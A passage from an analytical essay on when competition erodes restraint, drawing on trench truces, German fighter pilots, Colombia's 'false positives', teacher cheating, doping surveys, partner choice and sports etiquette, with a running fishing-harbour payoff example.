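One reply is that armies can change a soldier's payoffs. A reader who commented on Gelman's 2010 post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years in my criticism of Axelrod's Evolution of Cooperation* argued that in a single encounter soldiers would have done better to shoot and go home to fame and money. That is possible, but the dilemma then depends on rewards from outside the trenches, and most private soldiers could expect neither fame nor money. A review in The New York Review of Books treated the opposing units as the players, while granting that the men would rather be alive and free. A commander may want to weaken the enemy even at some risk to his men, so his unit can face a prisoner's dilemma even when the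 men do not.

The payoffs probably also differed by job. Gunners worked well behind the lines and could shell the enemy's infantry at little risk to themselves, while their own infantry suffered the reply. Ashworth describes how infantrymen got their gunners to answer enemy shelling by hitting the enemy's infantry, who would then press their own gunners to stop. This was reciprocity, but it worked through conflicts within each army, which a two-player game leaves out.

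Northcott and Alexandrova go further and argue that the prisoner's dilemma adds nothing to Ashworth's history, because it doesn't explain how truces began or why most of the front had none, and the soldiers already understood reciprocity. Northcott and Alexandrova are right that Axelrod's model leaves out much of what needs explaining. But regular retaliation and displays of marksmanship suggest that Gelman's account is also incomplete, since soldiers would have had little reason to deter shooting if nobody had ever been tempted to shoot.

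### Which codes left a record

Axelrod recalled that he found an excellent illustration of his ideas in a review of Ashworth's book, which he came across while considering what to do with his work on cooperation. An example chosen because it fits a theory is poor evidence for that theory. Any list of famous codes has the same problem. Duke Xiang is famous because his restraint was so unusual or did him so much harm, while the many commanders who attacked armies at river crossings are not remembered for it. Chroniclers are also more likely to mention a rule when somebody breaks it, so a rule that everyone kept is hard to find.

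The records also depend on who could write. Le Fèvre became chief herald to the Duke of Burgundy, a job that meant keeping track of knightly honour, so he had good reason to notice what happened to knights. No archer or peasant left a comparable account of Agincourt. Historians know about the secret trench truces largely because millions of ordinary soldiers could write letters and some lived long enough for Ashworth to interview them. Earlier armies may have had similar truces that nobody wrote down.

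These cases show that competition doesn't always destroy restraint, since ambitious Romans declined to exploit one another's defeats for about three centuries. They can't show how often such codes survive, because only Rosenstein and Ashworth tried to count the cases where restraint failed as well as those where it held. It is also hard to tell which feature of a code made it last, because Rome, Song, Qin and medieval France differed in so many ways. Comparing Lepidus and Brutus comes closest to a fair test, because they shared the defeat at Pallantia and only Lepidus had defied the senate's order. But they are only two men, and Brutus's earlier important victories in Spain may also have protected him.

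## What do measured cases show about rewarding people for results?

Large sets of records give better evidence than famous historical episodes because economists can use them to compare similar people who stood to gain different amounts from a good result. Examples include fighter pilots' combat claims, reports of killings in a civil war and pupils' answer sheets.

### Fighter pilots and their former comrades

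In the German air force of the Second World War, a pilot's standing depended mainly on how many enemy planes he had shot down. The armed forces also named a few outstanding men in a daily bulletin carried on the radio and in the press. *Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2022) used these mentions to measure how pilots behaved when someone they knew was honoured for his results.

Ager and colleagues assembled monthly records for 5,081 daytime fighter pilots who had claimed at least one victory. Pilots in the same squadron share the same weather and enemy, so their results rise and fall together whether or not anyone is mentioned in the bulletin. Ager and colleagues therefore looked at men who had once flown with the honoured pilot but now served in another squadron. For 72 of the 85 mentions, they also found pilots with similar recent records who could have been mentioned but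 weren't, and used those pilots' former comrades as a comparison group.

After a mention, former comrades shot down about 0.46 more planes a month than the comparison group would suggest. Their risk of disappearing from the records, which usually meant death, roughly doubled. The effect depended on skill:

| | Extra victories a month | Risk of disappearing from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Best fifth of pilots | 1.0 | 1.8 times as high, which could be chance |
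| All other pilots | 0.2 | 2.6 times as high |

Most pilots therefore ran a much higher risk of death for very few extra victories. Ager and colleagues can't say whether the air force gained overall, because that depends on how hard it was to replace the dead.

Ager and colleagues conclude that personal rivalry was a key motive for the pilots. What others thought of them doesn't seem to have been their main concern. If it had been, a pilot should have reacted more when most of the men he knew had also flown with the honoured pilot, since those men could compare the two, but he reacted less. If they are right about rivalry, the harbour's honour for the top boat could tempt skippers even if it brought them no tows, credit or berths, and ΔV, the value of good standing, should include the private value of winning.

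The study measures effort and risk-taking, not norm-breaking. A pilot who attacked from a bad position broke no rule. He could have cheated by claiming planes he hadn't shot down, but the air force required a witness for each victory and rejected many claims. One pilot, Heinz Knoke, received credit for 33 victories but not for another 19 that he claimed. Ager and colleagues leave out unconfirmed claims, so their results can't show whether rivalry made pilots less honest.

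One story from the Battle of Britain comes close to sabotage. The German pilots Werner Mölders and Adolf Galland had almost the same number of victories when Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, called Mölders to Berlin for three days of meetings. Mölders agreed to go only if Galland was grounded for the same three days. Göring accepted, losing the use of one of his best pilots to keep the contest fair.

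The study's main weakness is that the bulletin's editors did not choose the honoured pilots at random and may have had reasons that the pilots' scores don't reflect. But to explain the effect, those reasons would also have to influence old comrades at distant bases, because the effect was not clearly weaker when the two men's airfields were hundreds of miles apart.

### Civilians reported as guerrillas

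A German pilot needed a real wreck and a witness. In Colombia, soldiers could produce false evidence of success by murdering somebody.

After Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002, during a long war with left-wing guerrillas, the army began to reward soldiers more heavily for killing guerrillas. Soldiers received money, holidays and medals, and officers improved their chances of promotion. Over the next six years, soldiers across the country lured civilians to remote places, killed them, put weapons on the bodies and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these killings "false positives". The United Nations estimates that there may have been as many as 5,000 victims.

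In *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (2020), Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues studied the killings using records that a Jesuit organisation compiles from clergy and newspaper reports. They counted incidents in which soldiers killed civilians and passed them off as rebels, and incidents in which government forces killed real rebels.

| Average per municipality per year | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
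|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents with false positives | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Incidents with real rebels killed | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.058 |

False positives became thirteen times as common while the rewards were in force, and incidents with real rebels barely increased. But peace talks had also collapsed, the guerrillas were retreating to remote areas, and the army nearly tripled in size over the decade. To separate the effect of the rewards from these other changes, Acemoglu and colleagues compared different places in the same years.

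To test this, the researchers compared brigades led by colonels with brigades led by generals. Generals had previously commanded the brigades, but the army grew faster than it could train generals, so it put colonels in charge of many brigades. Promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career, so colonels had more to gain from a high body count. If the rewards caused the killings, false positives should have increased more under colonels than under generals.

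They did, in data from 893 municipalities, after Acemoglu and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between places and for nationwide changes from year to year. The gap was absent in 2002 and again in 2009, after public anger over the murder of 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá, had led the government to withdraw the rewards. By then colonels commanded a larger share of brigades than before, so the killings probably did not happen simply because colonels were less experienced or worse at controlling their men.

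Prosecutors and judges were supposed to investigate combat deaths, so soldiers had less to gain from a murder if a local court was likely to expose it. Acemoglu and colleagues measured the weakness of local courts by the share of complaints against public officials in 1995–1999 that concerned judicial staff. During the reward period, false positives increased more in places with weak courts, but killings of real rebels did not. This is evidence against the idea that the civilians died by accident in heavier fighting. So is the careless staging of some scenes, including one where the victim's boots were on the wrong feet.

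These comparisons explain only a small part of the increase. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that there would have been 6 to 7 per cent fewer false positives if generals had commanded every brigade, and 9 to 10 per cent fewer if every court had been as good as the best. Neither change would have much changed the number of real rebels killed. The comparisons can't measure the rewards' effect everywhere at once, which may have been far larger.

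Acemoglu and colleagues also say that their estimates do not establish causation. The result for colonels is less robust than the result for courts. It shrinks and becomes statistically insignificant without controls for local conditions, while the result for courts hardly changes when each municipality is allowed its own long-run trend.

Testimony from one brigade shows how ranking could add to the pressure. Colonel Borja confessed to 57 false positives. He said his commander, Colonel Peña, wanted the brigade to rank first in rebels killed, and that the army pushed out or transferred officers who missed their quota. After a general took over the brigade and investigated, its reported killings fell from 181 to 60 a year.

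Skippers in the harbour could not change the chance of detection, *d*, but Colombian officers could sometimes lower it. Acemoglu and colleagues report cases in which officers corrupted or obstructed the courts. They also find that courts got worse during the reward period in places where more colonels were in command. The statistical evidence for this is weaker, because in some versions of the analysis these places already differed in 2002. Still, an officer who gains more from false results clearly also gains more from a court that can't expose them.

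### Teachers who changed the answers

People also cheat for results in ordinary workplaces, in countries with working courts. American schools came under growing pressure to raise test scores in the 1990s. According to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, teachers in some Californian schools could receive up to $25,000 if scores rose enough, and in other states the entire staff of a failing school might have to reapply for their jobs. A teacher can raise scores by teaching well, but also by correcting pupils' answers or filling in blanks before she hands in the papers.

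Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, searched test records from Chicago's public schools for evidence of cheating by teachers. They combined two signs. One was an unexpected change in a class's scores, particularly a large gain that disappeared the next year, when the pupils had a different teacher. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of difficult questions.

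Either sign can have an innocent cause. Some classes have a good year, and pupils who learned from the same teacher often give the same answers. But an honest class is much less likely to show both signs. If one honest class in 20 showed each sign, and the two were unrelated, only one honest class in 400 would show both. If one in 50 of all classes showed both, most of those classes would probably have cheated.

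Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary school classrooms each year. The estimate is a minimum because their method misses anyone who changed only a few answers. They also found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

The method could later be checked, because Chicago's school authorities retested some classes under close supervision, so that teachers couldn't touch the answer sheets. Scores fell sharply in the classes the method had picked out and held up well in classes whose gains had looked honest. This is unusually good evidence that somebody had altered the answers in the classes picked out, but it doesn't show who did it.

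Even with jobs and money at stake, most classes showed no sign of serious cheating. But a small share of teachers who cheat can make up a large share of those who look most successful. Suppose that a district has 2,000 classes, and that teachers cheat in 100 of them. If 5 per cent of honest classes and 60 per cent of cheating ones make large gains, that gives 95 honest classes and 60 cheating ones. Cheating classes are then 5 per cent of the total but 39 per cent of those with large gains. If the district promotes the teachers of classes with large gains, or tells others to copy them, it will spread cheating much faster than the overall 5 per cent rate suggests.

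### Two jobs and one measure

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard explanation for such problems in 1991. Most jobs involve several tasks, and an employer can measure some of them much better than others. If she pays more for a task she can measure well, workers may take time and effort away from the others.

Suppose that Marta hires a deckhand to haul fish and mend nets. She can count the fish, but she can't tell how well he has mended the nets until much later. She pays him *s* for each unit of effort on hauling, and he takes pride in his mending, which is worth 1 to him per unit. Let *x* be his effort on hauling and *y* his effort on mending. The total cost to him is (*x*² + *y*² + *xy*)/2, where the last term means that time spent on one job makes the other more tiring. He adds effort to each job until another unit would cost him as much as it brings him, so

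*s* = *x* + *y*/2 and 1 = *y* + *x*/2.

| Pay for hauling, *s* | Effort on hauling | Effort on mending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

When Marta doubles his pay from 1 to 2, he triples his effort on hauling and stops mending the nets, though he is no lazier or less proud of his work than before. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if a job includes an important task the employer can't measure, she may do best to pay a fixed wage, even when she can measure the rest of the output perfectly. Restraint is often such a task, since a buyer who counts crates rewards fishing and gives no credit for stopping at ten.

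In Colombia, the problem went beyond neglect, because soldiers could increase the measured result by doing harm. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the multitask model to cover this by having soldiers divide their effort between fighting real guerrillas and producing false positives. In the model, some false positives pass as real, and more of them do where courts are weak.

In a simple version of the model, the two kinds of effort have the same costs as the deckhand's two jobs, and no civilians die by accident. If half or fewer of the false positives pass as real, soldiers produce none, however large the reward. If 80 per cent pass, soldiers put 0.4 units of effort into false positives for each unit of reward, and their effort against real guerrillas falls from 1 unit to 0.8. Doubling the reward doubles both kinds of effort. As with the honour for the top boat, a larger reward is safe only if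 enough false positives are detected.

Acemoglu and colleagues also quote a rule from the economist Canice Prendergast, who advises against pay for performance when the same person diagnoses a problem and cures it. Colombian soldiers decided who was a guerrilla and then earned a reward for killing him. Mechanics at the American chain Sears, whose pay depended on performance, persuaded customers to buy repairs they didn't need. The mechanic who was afraid to replace engines had the opposite incentive, but in both cases customers couldn't tell what the car had needed.

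### Laboratories that publish more

The teachers and soldiers knew they were cheating. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath argued in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) that rewards for results can also make scientific methods worse without anyone intending it.

Their argument rests on a computer model in which a hundred laboratories test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. A laboratory that takes more care makes fewer mistakes but completes fewer tests. Journals publish new results when they are positive, and a laboratory's success depends mostly on how much it has published. From time to time a laboratory closes, and a successful one founds a replacement. No laboratory ever decides to lower its standards, but each replacement inherits its founder's methods with small random changes.

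At the starting level of care, a laboratory detects 80 per cent of true effects and reports an effect in 5 per cent of cases where there is none. In 1,000 tests, 100 of which involve a true effect, it publishes 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 36 per cent of its findings are false. With the least possible care, it reports an effect in 67 per cent of cases where there is none and publishes 80 true findings and 600 false ones, so 88 per cent are false. It also completes 1.6 times as many tests in the same period, and so publishes nearly nine times as many papers. Over many generations, careless methods take over. Having laboratories repeat each other's work and expose false findings slows this change but doesn't stop it.

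The model shows only that selection could have this effect. Smaldino and McElreath also looked at reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. Power to detect small effects averaged only 24 per cent and did not improve, although statisticians had complained about low power for decades. That fits their argument, but habit or a lack of money for larger studies could also explain it. Florian Kohrt and colleagues rebuilt the model in 2023 and confirmed its main conclusions, though they did not test them against real laboratories. They also corrected a programming error that had affected how often the simulated laboratories repeated each other's work.

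Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein came closer to a test in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), a study of biologists who work out the shapes of proteins. A public database grades each structure's quality by objective measures. Hill and Stein found that the most promising proteins attracted more competition, and that scientists finished those structures sooner but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. This supports the idea that rewarding speed lowers quality, though the scientists may have known they were rushing.

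Daniele Fanelli and colleagues found more mixed results in 2015, when they compared researchers whose papers had been retracted with researchers whose similar papers had not. Retractions were more likely in countries that paid researchers cash for publications. But productive researchers, and those with high-impact work, were less likely to have a paper retracted. Retractions mostly reflect misconduct, so this is weak evidence about honest researchers with poor methods. Neither study followed methods from successful laboratories to the laboratories their former members founded, which would be the most direct test of the model.

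### When rewards for results worked

In other cases, people who earned more for better results did better work. Edward Lazear studied Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. When it began to pay fitters by the windscreen instead of by the hour, output per worker rose by 44 per cent. Fitters could have saved time by working carelessly, but if a windscreen failed because of a bad fit, the company could trace it to the person who had installed it, and that person had to redo the job without pay.

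Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman tested teacher bonuses in several hundred village schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They chose which schools got bonuses at random, so their evidence on cause and effect is stronger than any from Colombia or Chicago. After two years, pupils in schools with bonuses were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language, a substantial gain. These pupils also did better in science and social studies, which earned no bonus, so teachers don't seem to have neglected them. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found no evidence of harmful side effects.

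Two features of their programme probably helped. Outside staff ran the tests, so teachers had little chance to alter the answers. The bonus also depended on how much a school's own pupils improved, so one school could earn it without another losing it. The programme didn't vary these features separately, so it's unclear which of them mattered.

Even when nobody cheats, a bonus can raise a score without much improving what the score is meant to measure. In a randomised trial in Kenya, Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer found that bonuses for teachers improved pupils' results in the exams that counted towards the bonus, but not in other exams. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions, but came to school no more often than before.

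Acemoglu and colleagues point out that studies in which incentives worked well for public servants usually come from places with some other form of monitoring. Two programmes in the Indian state of Rajasthan show how much that monitoring matters. Both rewarded attendance, a form of conduct, and so avoided some of the problems of rewarding results. Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan studied one in which village teachers' pay depended on the number of days they attended. The teachers had to be photographed with their pupils at the start and end of each day, using cameras with tamper-proof clocks. Absence fell by 21 percentage points compared with other schools, and pupils learned more.

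Abhijit Banerjee, Duflo and Rachel Glennerster studied a similar scheme for government nurses, who had to stamp the time on a register and could lose pay for absence. Attendance improved at first, but the local health administration let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", and within a year and a half the scheme had no effect. By contrast, the charity that ran the teachers' schools had enforced its own rule. Colombian colonels had even less reason than the nurses' supervisors to question a result, because every false positive their soldiers reported could help the colonels become generals.

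## What allows restraint to survive among competitors?

Bonuses for results did the least harm where someone independent could check the results. Sports officials also check how athletes won, and they take the win away from anyone who broke the rules to get it.

### Taking back the medal

Doping control raises *d*, the chance that a violator is caught and loses the win. The honour for the top boat could reward restraint only if *d* was above 29 per cent, or above 40 per cent if the rival was also cheating. Athletes who use banned drugs seem to face a much smaller risk of being caught in any one year. Laboratories analysed 288,865 samples in 2023 and found signs of doping in 0.80 per cent of them, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*.

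Researchers estimate how many athletes dope with a survey that keeps each person's answer private. An athlete thinks of somebody whose birthday they know. If it falls in the first ten days of a month, the athlete says whether it is in the first half of the year. If it falls later in the month, the athlete says whether they have doped in the past twelve months. Nobody else knows which question the athlete answered, but researchers can still estimate the share who doped from the total number of yeses. Of 1,000 athletes, about 329 will answer the birthday question, and half of those will say yes. If 457 say yes altogether, then about 293 of the other 671 have admitted doping, or 43.6 per cent of them.

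In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), Rolf Ulrich, Harrison Pope and colleagues estimated the share of athletes who had doped at two competitions in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics and the Pan-Arab Games. Their estimate for the Pan-Arab Games was 57.1 per cent. After allowing for athletes who might have misunderstood or lied, they put the rates at no less than 30 per cent for the World Championships and 45 per cent for the Pan-Arab Games.

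The researchers also used a second survey. At the World Championships athletes answered both, while at the Pan-Arab Games chance decided which of the two each athlete got. Athletes who took the second survey read a list of statements, all but one of them about birthdays, and reported only how many were true. At the Pan-Arab Games, the average should have been 2 if nobody had doped and higher if anybody had, but it was 1.95. So some athletes must have reported too few. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, assumed that these athletes were hiding something and had picked a low number at random. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that athletes had to keep count in their heads and could easily have missed a true statement. The two assumptions give very different results:

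| | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday question | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Count of true statements, Petróczi and colleagues | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Count of true statements, Ulrich and colleagues | 36.7% | 39.9% |
| Positive drug tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |

The last row comes from *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a review of blood doping. Neither assumption fits the counts better at both events. But the surveys at the Pan-Arab Games also asked about vitamins and other legal supplements, which about 70 per cent of elite athletes take. The birthday method estimated supplement use at 70 per cent, while Petróczi and colleagues' analysis estimated it at 8.6 per cent. Their low supplement estimate is a good reason to distrust their low figures for doping, though it doesn't prove that the higher figures are correct.

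Most other surveys of this type have found less doping. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues combined 34 of them in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (2026) and estimated that 14.1 per cent (margin of error 8.9 to 21.1) of competitive athletes in multi-sport samples had doped in the past year. Many of these athletes competed at lower levels. In the studies that checked, an average of 29 per cent of respondents had not followed the instructions. Random answers push the estimate towards 50 per cent, while dopers who lie push it down.

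Sagoe and colleagues also report that 0.6 to 0.7 per cent of tested athletes are sanctioned each year, some of them for accidental violations. If both figures described the same athletes, officials would catch about one doper in twenty each year. If the harbour caught violators at that rate, with the honour worth 10 and the other numbers as before, Marta would gain about 2.5 by exceeding the quota while Joel kept to it. A further penalty would deter her only if it were about 50, five times the value of the honour.

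A twenty-year-old runner might lose that much from a long ban, but one about to retire would lose little. An athlete who dopes for ten years, with a one in twenty risk of being caught each year, has a 40 per cent chance of being caught eventually, and officials may then take away earlier titles too. So the yearly figure understates the deterrent, at least for people who care about keeping their titles.

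Testing may well restrain some athletes. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* estimates that between 6.5 and 9.2 per cent of elite American athletes had doped in the past year, and found that doping was no more common in the sports officials consider riskiest. This could be because those sports also have the most testing. But testing fails if the testers want their own side to win. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials swapped athletes' dirty urine samples for clean ones.

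### Needing allies as well as wins

A skipper who wins the honour for the top boat still needs tows, a crew and perhaps a partner to share the price of an engine. If other skippers choose whom to work with based on conduct, good standing has a second source of value, ΔV, that a violator can lose even while winning the honour.

The biologist Gilbert Roberts argued in 1998 that when people choose partners by their conduct, they will compete to be generous, which he called competitive altruism. According to *Biological trade and markets*, people want to be known as the most generous, and being merely generous may not be enough to be chosen. Whether competition weakens a norm therefore depends on what people must do to come first. Skippers who compete for the most crates have a reason to break the quota, but they would have a reason to help more if they competed to be the most generous. Choosing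 partners by their conduct also need not require any sacrifice from the chooser. *Why humans might help strangers* points out that a productive partnership can itself reward the person chosen for having helped others.

In 2007, Pat Barclay and Robb Willer tested whether people give more when others can choose them as partners. According to *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, two people could each give away up to 10 dollars, and the experimenters doubled the gifts. A third person then joined one of the two for another game. Chance decided which one in two versions of the experiment, and the newcomer chose in another. People gave more when the newcomer could choose than when the newcomer saw their gifts but chance decided the pairing.

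A later experiment, *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, did not find this increase. Its participants could spend money to intervene when one person had treated another badly, and they spent about the same whether others could choose them as partners or only watch them. The results may differ because chosen players in Barclay and Willer's experiment went on to a game that began with fresh money, while those in the later experiment might receive nothing from their new partner. If this explanation is right, the prospect of being chosen restrains people only when being chosen brings a reliable benefit.

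Suppose that nobody inspects the catch, the honour is worth 10 and Joel keeps to the quota. If Marta exceeds the quota, she gains 1 immediately and raises her chance of the honour from 0.5 to 0.7, which is worth another 2 to her next season. If half the harbour's skippers know what she did and refuse to work with her, good partnerships must be worth at least 6.2 to keep her within the quota. If the honour is worth 100, they must be worth at least 42. The threat of losing partnerships can therefore protect restraint much more easily when the prize is modest than when it is huge.

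Marta's restraint should win her partners from Joel if other skippers know about it. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) asked people to choose between partners who differed in wealth and fairness. People usually chose a poor, fair partner over a rich, stingy one, especially if the rich partner's wealth might not last. When both partners were equally fair or equally unfair, people usually chose the richer one. So if skippers can't tell who kept to the quota, they will probably choose whoever lands the most fish.

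People who report on others' conduct are often competing to be chosen themselves, so they may lie. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* found that people cooperated more when others could select them for later games, and that those who cooperated passed on more honest messages than those who didn't. The envelope experiment was less encouraging, since people marked down their rivals' work. But only one worker in each group could win the prize in that experiment, and a harbour usually has room for more than one good partner.

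### Restraint as a show of strength

Some competitors can give up an advantage and still expect to win. If others know this, restraint shows them that a person is strong and therefore a useful ally.

In *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001) work out when such a signal can last. Some members of a group are strong and others weak, but nobody can see which. Each can benefit the group at some loss to themselves, and the weak lose more by doing so. Everybody then picks an ally. The signal is honest if the alliances it attracts are worth more than the strong lose by sending it and less than the weak would lose.

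In the quota example, suppose a quarter of skippers are strong. Against a typical rival, a strong skipper wins the honour 80 per cent of the time by keeping to the quota and 85 per cent by going over it. A weak one wins 40 per cent of the time by keeping to it and 60 per cent by going over. If the honour is worth 10, and leaving aside the value of the extra fish, restraint lowers the strong skipper's expected payoff by 0.5 and the weak one's by 2. Suppose also that each skipper picks one restrained skipper as a partner for the winter, and that being picked is worth 0.3. If only the strong show restraint, each of them is picked by four people on average and gains 1.2. This is more than a strong skipper loses through restraint, but less than a weak one would lose by copying her.

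The result depends on how many skippers are strong. If fewer than 15 per cent were, each restrained skipper would attract so many partners that the weak would keep to the quota too, and restraint would no longer show who was strong. If more than 60 per cent were, each restrained skipper would attract too few partners for restraint to be worthwhile, even for the strong. Gintis and colleagues point out that if strong members do better and their children or pupils inherit their strength, the strong become more common until signalling is no longer worthwhile. Other influences, such as strong parents having weak children, can prevent this.

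A norm that works this way can't restrain everybody. In the example, three quarters of the skippers exceed the quota, and the others' restraint impresses people only because so many exceed it. An observer who sees the strongest competitor show restraint while the rest cheat might blame their characters, when they are too weak to hold back safely. Duke Xiang of Song was also too weak to do so when he let a stronger army cross the river.

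People can also show strength by doing harm. Gintis and colleagues mention bullying, brawling and the destruction of valuable goods at some feasts of the Kwakiutl, a people of Canada's Pacific coast. In their basic model, harmful signalling can be as stable as helpful signalling, and so can no signalling. They give several reasons why helpful signals might prevail. For example, someone who feeds the whole group can probably also feed an ally, and food draws a larger audience than a fight with no prize. If those reasons don't apply, fishers in a harbour may come to admire the skipper who breaks the quota most openly.

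Fieldwork on Mer, an island between Australia and New Guinea, gives the theory some support. Smith and other anthropologists found that men who hunted turtles for public feasts, and kept little of the meat, had more children than other men. Hunting may have brought them admirers, but men who were already healthy and well connected may also have been more likely to hunt.

### When losing costs less

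A harbour can also make people less desperate to win by reducing ΔV, the gap between winning and losing. Roman voters forgave defeated generals, and medieval captors let knights buy their freedom, so the losers could recover.

In sumo wrestling, one loss can matter far more than the others. A wrestler in the top divisions fights 15 bouts in a tournament. He usually rises in rank with eight wins and falls with seven, so the eighth win is worth several times as much as any other. Mark Duggan and Steven Levitt studied results from 1989 to 2000. They found that wrestlers who came to the last day with seven wins and seven losses beat opponents who already had eight wins about 80 per cent of the time, although their records suggested they would win about half. The next time the same two met, the wrestler who had needed the win usually lost.

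The wrestlers were apparently repaying one another for deliberately losing bouts, a form of direct reciprocity that helped them break the rules of the sport. Extra effort might explain the unusual number of wins on the last day, but it doesn't explain the losses that followed. Duggan and Levitt found that the pattern disappeared when the press reported on match-fixing. A smoother scale of promotion would give wrestlers much less reason to trade wins.

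However, lower stakes alone rarely make restraint worthwhile. Where inspectors catch few violators, a smaller honour makes violation less attractive, but Marta would still gain 1 from the extra fish even if the honour were worth nothing. If the harbour catches half of all violators, reducing the honour's value from 100 to 10 does harm. Marta won't risk losing an honour worth 100, so she stays honest whatever Joel does, but with an honour worth 10 she stays honest only if he does too.

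Losers must also believe that the limit will hold, which was hard in Rome once Sulla had published his lists of enemies.

### Helmets

In 1973 the economist Thomas Schelling asked why ice hockey players went without helmets even though they knew the danger. He quoted a player who thought this was foolish but went without one because the others did, and who said nobody would mind if the league required helmets.

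The player's position makes sense if a helmet slightly reduces how well he sees or hears. Suppose that winning is worth 10, a helmet saves the player 0.3 in expected injuries, and wearing one against a bareheaded opponent reduces his chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.45. If he alone wears one, he gains 0.3 in safety and loses 0.5 in expected winnings. If both wear one, each has a 0.5 chance of winning and is 0.3 better off than if neither did. He will therefore refuse to wear a helmet but vote for a rule that makes everybody wear one, because the rule also changes what his opponents do.

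Such a rule removes the restrained player's disadvantage from the condition for restraint, since his rivals are now restrained too. It still needs enforcement, because an opponent who took his helmet off would gain the same 0.05. A referee can easily see a bare head, so *d* is close to 1. A ban on doping has the same logic, and many athletes would presumably vote for one, but doping can't be detected by sight.

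In 1979, the National Hockey League began requiring helmets, but only for players who signed their first contract after that June. The last player without one, Craig MacTavish, retired in 1997. About 70 per cent of players already wore helmets voluntarily when the rule took effect. The disadvantage of wearing one may have been smaller than they thought, or it may have mattered less as more opponents wore helmets.

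Agreement is harder when a limit would hurt some players more than others. A fighter who frightens opponents has less reason to vote for rules against rough play, and a champion who wins under the present rules may oppose any change. Players also can't bind a rival who hasn't joined. If crews in one bay agree to fish less, crews from the next bay may catch the fish they leave. A limit that suits all the competitors may also be bad for everybody else, as it was for the railways' customers.

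### People who wouldn't cheat anyway

Many people keep to a rule even when nobody could catch them. *The Puzzle of Prosociality* (Gintis, 2001) discusses the sociological explanation that they have internalised the norm and would feel bad about breaking it. That feeling reduces *g*, the gain from violation. If the honour is worth 10 and the harbour catches one violator in five, guilt that lowers Marta's payoff by 2 is enough to make her pass up the 1.54 she would otherwise gain.

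The best evidence comes from experiments in which people roll a die or toss a coin in private and earn more for reporting a better result. Nobody can tell whether any one person lied, but researchers can compare all the reports with what chance would produce. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined data from 90 such experiments, which had more than 44,000 participants in total. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, but the sums were usually small and nobody's career was at stake.

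Guilt doesn't automatically grow with the prize. If the honour is worth 100, Marta gains 6.4 from a violation, so losing 2 to guilt no longer deters her. She may also notice that the people who rise in the harbour lack such scruples.

Selection can remove a norm even if no individual ever changes her mind. Suppose that nobody inspects, and that 95 per cent of skippers have internalised the quota while the rest violate it. Skippers of the same kind have even odds against each other, but a violator beats a restrained skipper 70 per cent of the time. If each season's winners train all the new skippers, who learn their habits, the restrained share falls to 93 per cent after one round of training, 77 per cent after five and 42 per cent after nine. The decline is slow at first because there are few violators to learn from, so people in the harbour could easily conclude that the norm was safe.

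Gintis notes that children in real communities learn from their parents and peers as well as from prominent adults, which slows the norm's decline if most parents still believe in it. But prominent adults teach many children, so it matters a great deal who becomes prominent. Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz compared young people in 23 countries using the die-rolling method and found more lying in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and electoral fraud. This fits the idea that people lose a norm when they see others profit by breaking it, but it could also mean that less honest societies end up with more corruption.

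### Waiting for a fallen rider

Professional cyclists have an unwritten rule against attacking a race leader who has just crashed, and many extend it to a leader whose equipment has broken. No official enforces the rule, and a rider who ignores it keeps the time he gains.

The rule against attacking a rival who has crashed held at the Tour de France in July 2003. Lance Armstrong led Jan Ullrich by only 15 seconds when a spectator's bag caught his handlebar on the climb to Luz Ardiden and pulled him to the ground. Ullrich slowed down, and another rider, Tyler Hamilton, waved at the group to wait. Armstrong caught up, attacked and won the stage by 40 seconds. He finished the Tour 61 seconds ahead of Ullrich. Some observers have questioned how much Ullrich slowed, but he did not use the crash to attack.

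Ullrich had several reasons to wait. Armstrong had waited for him two years earlier, when Ullrich rode off the road on a descent. Millions of people saw the crash on television, so an attack would have been widely noticed. Cyclists also need allies more than most competitors do. They save a lot of energy by taking turns to shelter one another from the wind, and rivals can refuse to take a turn with somebody they dislike. Ullrich was strong enough to hope to win later in the week. He may also have thought that attacking was wrong.

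But all three men later admitted to doping during their careers, so conscience alone probably doesn't explain why they waited for a fallen rival. Waiting was an unwritten rule with no official penalty, but everybody could see who kept it, whereas tests rarely caught doping even though it carried a ban.

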